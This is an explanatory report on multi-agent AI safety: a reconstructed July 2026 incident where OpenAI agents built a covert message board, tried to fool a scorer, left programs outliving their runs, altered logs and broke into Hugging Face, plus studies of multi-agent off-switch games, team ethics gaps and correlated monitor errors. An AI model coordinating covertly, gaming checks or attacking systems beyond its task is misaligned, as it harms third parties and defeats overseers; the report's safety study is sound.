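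A goal that appears only in one context should be easier to deal with, because people can change the context or start a fresh copy of the model, and the agent doesn't spend the rest of its time waiting for a chance to act. Anderson agrees that a coordinated group of schemers would be worse. But he points out that companies run many copies of the same model at once, often on shared code and documents. If something in that material triggers the goal in one copy, it may well trigger it in the others.

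Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day. If the chances are independent, about ten agents misbehave each day, and the chance of more than thirty misbehaving on the same day is negligible. Now suppose the same trigger affects them all, so that nothing happens on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 misbehave on the other day. The average is still ten a day, but a company that can handle ten misbehaving agents may be unable to handle a thousand. Testing the agents one at a time would give the same 1% in both cases.

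Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same software project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety outside such experiments, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models. That variety helps least inside an AI laboratory, where many copies of one model may work on the same code.

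Anderson argues that copies of a model can become dangerous as a group without a lasting goal, or even a plan to cooperate, if they meet the same trigger at the same time. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because tests show no goal that it pursues consistently across situations, but those tests can be accurate and still miss this danger. Anderson therefore recommends that the system monitoring a group of agents run on a different model, preferably from a different family, so that whatever triggers the agents is less likely to trigger their monitor too.

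## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents joined forces in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a hacking test found a way to send each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to communicate or to attack anyone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

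### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Not every weakness gives an attacker a way in, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

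From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where any agent could create folders that the others could see.

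On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas by creating a folder with the request as its name. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

With so many agents, only one had to think of this. If each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is

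1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The rest only had to find the board. Other agents had started a separate one about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

### A mistake about the scorer

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. (To say that the agents believed in the check means that they wrote about it in their reasoning and acted on it.)

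The agents therefore looked for a way to make a flag seem legitimate. Those that had already seen the calculated flag for their own task described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find that flag in their records. OpenAI notes that days of further work did not improve their scores.

### How did a coordinator arise?

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder came across the board. The new agent had a much larger computing budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the end of the name). It noted that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, and began handing out tasks.

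PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. One project aimed to find out how the scorer worked. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Another agent had proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board after the agent stopped, and a few agents had tried this with limited success. PHASEONE[big] revived the idea and put a series of agents in charge of it. They recruited agents that were close to the end of their budgets, and a dozen or more others helped one recruit prepare. After that recruit submitted its answer, the board received the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

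A single agent couldn't have learned this, no matter how long it ran. Wijk and colleagues count it among several results that agents working alone probably couldn't have achieved.

PHASEONE[big] had less control than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* suggests by calling it the "new boss". It sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. It didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated. It couldn't reward or punish anyone, so its influence depended on its long remaining life, the founder's notes and the other agents' readiness to accept instructions.

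### Why did agents risk their own tasks?

Many of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make its task impossible to finish. One agent volunteered to test whether it could force its computer to restart. It promised to report back but was never heard from again, and the others warned against repeating the test.

The agents' situation made such sacrifices cheap. Suppose an experiment would ruin an agent's own chance of passing, *p*, but would raise the chance of each of *N* other agents by *d*. If the agent values another's success at a fraction *w* of its own, it should volunteer when

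*wNd* > *p*

With 300 other agents and *d* = 0.1%, the experiment gives the group an expected 0.3 extra passes. An agent that thinks it has a 1% chance of passing should volunteer even if it values another agent's success only a thirtieth as much as its own. An agent with a 60% chance should volunteer only if it values another's success at least twice as much as its own. Many agents had impossible tasks or thought they had been poisoned, so a little concern for the others was enough to justify volunteering.

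Some agents reasoned this way. One poisoned agent hesitated to give up a very large remaining budget, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own a few minutes before submitting. It estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the possible benefit at less than 5%.

Other agents gave in to pressure. One had agreed to an experiment that would destroy its chance of finishing, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told the first that it was already poisoned, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. The first agent appears to have gone ahead, citing "continuity and fairness". Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work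 without contributing.

### Where coordination broke down

The agents developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could claim a job as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a proposal. These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate hesitated to replace it without permission. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

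But nobody could enforce the rules. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another discovered that someone had changed a shared program despite its HOLD, so the program would now do the wrong thing. During the attack, some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked the queue others were using.

Impersonation was also a problem, because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents started adding digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

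The most damaging failure was the group's mistake about the scorer, which better teamwork couldn't have fixed. Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents confirmed the claim about the scorer to each other, though none of them had seen the check happen. If a hundred agents repeat one agent's reading of a paper, they add no new evidence. A signature could show who had made a claim, but not whether it was true.

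### Joining the attack

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, they broke into the company's servers and spread through its systems, taking credentials and some private data. As news of the first success reached the board, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 then on the board. New agents joined in soon after they arrived.

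The 90% describes a largely self-selected group, so it doesn't mean that nine out of ten OpenAI agents would join such an attack. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, and the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6% of them. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several.

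| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

The model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits better than OpenAI's, which puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, because the agents could already calculate the flags. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is also more worrying, because a way to fool the scorer would work on every task, while a stolen solution works on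 only one.

Many agents treated what the others were doing as permission, though few joined mainly to help them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

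The same deference could also restrain agents. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI reports that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But doubts about ethics rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

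Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the Hugging Face break-in.

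### Did training teach them to cooperate?

OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to subordinate agents and to exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models extended this habit to situations where they had no such tool. During training, some agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes and began using the same systems to cooperate. Cooperating could help them earn reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

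OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model had also trained while earlier agents were using the software store as a message board, so it may have learned to do the same, as well as learning a general habit of cooperation.

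According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training models as subordinates also made them defer to other agents. This would explain why so many accepted assignments from agents with no authority over them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models also cheated and probed their surroundings more as training went on. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the multi-agent tasks.

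A similar case involving another company's model suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's training. Anderson summarises a 4 August report by the UK AI Security Institute on tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Mythos 5 also pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the OpenAI case. He thinks Anthropic probably also trains its agents as subordinates, and that confirming this would help show how easily such training leads to unauthorised cooperation.

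### How reliable is the account?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first 285 or so transcripts they received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the collection. They estimate that the collection covers slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

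Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for the investigators to read in full, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. They saw no sign that it lied, but couldn't rule this out.

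The count of about 1,200 agents came from a simple text search, so it is firmer than the figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives, which depend on the model's judgement. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of transcripts, but OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

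OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigation didn't cover the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

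Nobody was watching the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI had monitors that could do so but did not run them. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### A crowd, an outlier or a warning?

Simon, who studies how people communicate in disasters, compares the agents to a human crowd. When an earthquake or an attack cuts people off from their usual channels, they gather on whatever channel still works. Strangers form groups, invent rules, accept leaders and take risks for one another. The agents did all of this. Simon infers that a group can coordinate well while being wrong about the facts and exceeding its authority.

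The comparison describes the agents' organisation better than it explains it. Simon looked for matches among behaviours that investigators had already singled out, so he can't say how typical they were. The models had learned from a huge amount of human writing, which was probably the source of the individual behaviours, but the task and the training may have determined how those behaviours combined. Even when an agent called its own act altruistic, that didn't show what caused the act.

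OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. On this view, the agents were seeking a high score under unusual conditions. OpenAI's later tests partly support this view. Adding the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models could reduce the rate of attempts to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

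Even if the attack was an outlier, agents had communicated with each other before, building message boards in training in May and again in June. Simon also describes OpenAI agents that began leaving notes in May on a neglected German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Impossible tasks and long runs are also common outside tests, since people often give agents jobs that can't be done as described.

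OpenAI's timeline also includes several missed warnings. One team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accidentally wiped that board in early July when it rebuilt the store, then restarted the tests. It accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

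Speaking for herself, Cotra feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027, agents will be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

"Halfway" is a judgement, since there is no agreed scale, and some of the missing steps are large. The July agents had a narrow aim that didn't grow more ambitious, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it proved useless for the test. The group also lost its main coordinators when their runs ended. But its work had already continued beyond individual agents' runs, because agents running out of time passed on their notes. OpenAI didn't notice the agents until eight days after they broke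 into Hugging Face, even though they rarely tried to hide from people.

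## If each AI system is safe, is the group safe?

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, but companies often run many copies together. The tests are evidence about the group's safety only if safety "composes", meaning that a group of safe agents is also safe. The July 2026 incident showed that groups can do things their members probably couldn't do alone. Whether well-behaved members can form a badly behaved group is a separate question, which researchers have studied most precisely in a simple game about an off switch.

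### One agent and an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty can remove this reason. Their agent wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative, and it can do one of three things:

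- **Act** without asking, which yields *U*.
- **Wait** for the person, who either approves the plan (*U*) or switches the agent off (0).
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.

Suppose the program at North, one of the two coffee shops, is deciding whether to run a promotion that will either earn the owner $100 or lose $100. It estimates a 60% chance of a gain, so running the promotion is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 on average. If the owner can tell a good promotion from a bad one and will stop a bad one, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60. The program waits because the owner's decision provides information about what the owner wants, and it would do so even if it placed no value on obedience.

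This works only if the owner's judgement is good enough. If the program thinks a gain has probability *p* (at least a half) and the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *ε*, waiting is worth 100(*p* − *ε*) and acting is worth 100(2*p* − 1). The program should therefore wait when

*ε* < 1 − *p*

that is, when the owner is less likely to be wrong than the program is. A program that is 60% sure will wait for an owner who errs up to 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure will wait only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. Sometimes not waiting is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent would treat a competent adult the same way.

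The argument also gets weaker as AI systems learn more about the world. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent has no incentive to defer if it can observe everything the person can. Trying to fix this by giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less.

### Two agents and one overseer

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) gave several agents at once the same three choices of acting, switching off or waiting. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others had switched themselves off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and no equilibrium exists in which some agent does better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

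In Agrawal and colleagues' simplest example of a failure, two countries, A and B, each have an AI system that detects a threat to undersea cables. The example comes from an earlier version of their paper and is an illustration outside their formal model.

| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 4 |
| **A acts** | A 4, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

If B's system is off, A's gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. When both are running, A's system still does best to wait if B's waits, but it does best to act if B's acts. If *q* is the chance that B's system waits, A's should wait when

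6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 1/3.

Two systems that each prefer to ask their governments will therefore both act without asking if they distrust each other enough. The definition is strict, since it counts this group as incorrigible even though waiting is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both countries.

The countries in this example are rivals, but in the published version of the paper, the agents work for the same firm and have the same goal. Each controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. Each agent estimates that its own campaign will earn 0.48 and the other will lose 0.48, but both estimates are quite uncertain. The table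 shows each agent's estimate of the firm's profit, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone. If the other scraps its campaign, the remaining agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent picks at random, and both agents estimate that it is worse for the firm than both waiting.

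Agent 1 launches because, if it waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would run that campaign alone only if that was the best option, so waiting would always be at least as good as launching. The failure therefore depends on the manager's mistakes as well as the agents' beliefs.

Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which corrigibility does compose. If the profits from the two campaigns simply add up, the other campaign contributes the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so it can't affect agent 1's choice. Any number of individually corrigible agents then form a corrigible group. In general, when agent 2 launches, what matters is how much agent 1's campaign adds to the total. If agent 1's estimate of that amount follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it waits when

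|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

where *β* measures how error-prone the manager is. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects its campaign to earn 0.40 will wait. If running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15, the same agent expects to add 0.55, so it launches without asking.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it break the guarantee. But a small departure affects only agents near the limit. With the extra 0.15, only the agents that expected between 0.35 and 0.50 switch from waiting to launching. The advertising example is close to the limit too, since each agent alone prefers waiting by only about 0.01. The agents in that example also choose at the same moment, can't talk, and keep their opposite beliefs although each knows the other disagrees. If they could compare their evidence, they might both become less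 sure and decide to ask.

### A consultancy run by AI agents

Language models don't choose actions by solving such equations, so the game can't predict how a team of them will behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model, using the same twelve tasks.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each one on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company, so there was a known way to make money by harming people. The remaining two were software tasks. One was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for possible sepsis, when treating a patient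 cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. In the software team, a project manager assigned jobs, and coders approved each other's work. The single consultant received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its plan.

A language model used a rubric from consulting competitions to grade the business plans for usefulness. It graded their ethics against eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. For the software, usefulness meant more views or lower costs, and ethics meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer sepsis cases. The researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

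The teams scored higher on usefulness and lower on ethics than single agents. In one case reported by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. It refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It planned to find customers in low-income postcodes and sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance.

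Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. On the grader's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics overall, and 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the plans also scored the teams' plans lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents' plans. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it somewhat overstated the gap.

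The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager split up a task, agents given narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering who might be harmed. In the news task, single agents usually added rules to filter out suspicious articles, whereas teams usually just had a language model predict which articles would be popular. Second, agents that objected had little effect. Their colleagues ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them. One coder had built a balanced recommendation method but still approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation.

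Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer can make things worse, because each agent assumes that another is responsible for ethics. Reading transcripts can't establish this, but simple forms of extra review didn't close the gap. Changing the team's structure didn't help much either. They tested 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and found only small differences between flat and hierarchical ones.

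Changing the model made a much larger difference. The table shows how far the teams fell below single agents on ethics.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed. In the other two tasks, the gap nearly disappeared, along with most of the teams' business advantage. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the findings that Opus 4.1 teams were more effective and less ethical are largely the same result, which is that they gave up more ethics for profit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no consistent ethics gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly when working alone. The study is good evidence that tests of one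 agent can miss a problem in a team, but it doesn't show that teams are generally less ethical.

### The size of the group

A company might test a team of ten agents and then deploy a thousand. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number of agents can change what the group does, even if every agent stays the same.

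The researchers used a naming game in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five meetings and tries to maximise its own score, and nobody asks the group to agree. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word for all 1,365 possible memories, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

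Nearly all the groups settled on one word, but it wasn't always the word that the agents had started out favouring. Flint and colleagues found three patterns:

- **Amplification:** a slight preference among individuals became a strong one in the group.
- **Creation:** agents with no initial preference produced a group that consistently favoured one word.
- **Reversal:** the group settled on the word that its members had initially liked less.

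A simple vote shows how amplification can happen. If each agent has a 55% chance of picking a word, that word wins a majority 57% of the time with 3 agents, 84% with 101 and more than 99.9% with 1,001. The less popular word can win by luck in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows.

The other two patterns depend on how agents react to what they remember, so voting can't explain them. An agent might have no preference at first but lean towards one word after a mixed run of meetings. For example, GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

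The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test at one size is therefore a poor guide to another unless the tester knows that threshold. However, the game is very artificial, since every agent in a group ran on the same model, any agent could meet any other, and there were only two words. Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" to mean a difference between the group's choice and its members' preferences, which may or may not harm people.

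### When everyone makes the same mistake

Majority voting is also a reason to trust groups. If reviewers are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Many developers rely on the same idea when they ask several models to check a result.

Suppose five AI reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss a given fault with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the reviewers are identical, they all miss the same 10% of faults. If they share a blind spot covering just 2% of faults, and their other mistakes are independent, all five miss slightly more than 2% of faults. That is about 2,000 times the rate for fully independent reviewers, although each reviewer still misses only 10%.

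Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. If *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

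The right answer in Kohli's test was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of these "errors" were reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also share mistakes on other kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models a multiple-choice test. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

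Using different models gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between models from the same developer, so Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a model from another family still has some benefit. But errors also overlap more between accurate models, so this benefit may shrink as models improve.

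Agents can also cause trouble by all making the same choice, even if it would be harmless for one agent to make it. Of 30 Claude agents, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Duplication does more harm when agents make the same demands on a shared resource. In the job-queue experiment, the agents all flooded the system with requests and blocked nearly all of their own work.

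### What groups do better

Groups can also do more than single agents, and they sometimes correct their members' mistakes. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on its own part of the code.

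With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. However, the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. The group also built its own tools, and its members specialised in different kinds of flaw. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found nine that the group missed. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods.

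Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. Agents running on older models often wrote conflicting code that never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still combined most of their work. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

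A group should have the clearest advantage when each member knows something the others don't. Anthropic tested this by having four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had its own facts, which together favoured the right one. To succeed, the agents had to share these facts and persuade each other to change their minds.

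Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent that knew all the facts was right almost every time. Most of these groups would have done better by tossing a coin than by discussing the choice. They agreed on what everyone already knew, as often happens in human meetings. Mythos 5 also did well in a test where an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. It chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that scout lied often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

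These results suggest that better models can make better groups, as the newer Opus model did in the consultancy. But a more capable group isn't necessarily safer, because a group that is better at sharing facts is also better at sharing ways around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Good agents in bad company

A developer can train and test its own agents together, but it can't control the other agents they will meet. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that get a radio order to turn back because there are whales in the area. Ninety obey and catch nothing, while the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They expect well-behaved AI agents to face the same problem, since agents that follow a rule can lose out to agents that don't.

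This happens only where breaking the rule gives an agent an advantage, and GPT-5.5's results in the vending-machine contests suggest that it doesn't always. Where it does, making the obedient agents more obedient won't help them. Someone has to change what the others gain from breaking the rule, as automatic fines did in the experiment with colluding firms.

Bariach and Law therefore want people to invest as much in the rules and incentives that agents share as in the agents themselves, so that the system can withstand some bad actors. People have reputations, laws and courts, which make restraint less of a disadvantage, but agents have few equivalents. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, because the rules are more likely to hold when there are fewer bad actors.

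Shared rules also need someone to enforce them across companies. Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming-game study, thinks in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that the most likely outcome is a few large platforms tightly controlling their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among several institutions, as markets do. His proposed test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

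## Why are interacting AI systems hard to oversee, and what could help?

Baronchelli's test assumes that someone in authority can see what a group of agents is doing, judge it and stop it. Interaction makes all three harder. Agents can act faster than people can react and exchange more information than people can read. Together, they can also cause harm that no single agent is responsible for and behave in ways that tests of one agent don't reveal.

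### Speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the timeline from the inquiry by the regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The trouble began in the market for E-mini contracts, which let investors bet on the S&P 500 share index.

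- **2:32 p.m.:** A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:45:28:** Standing offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover.
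- **3:08:** The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the minutes before the pause. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, absorbed the fund's sales for nine minutes, then began selling aggressively too. Finally, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes.

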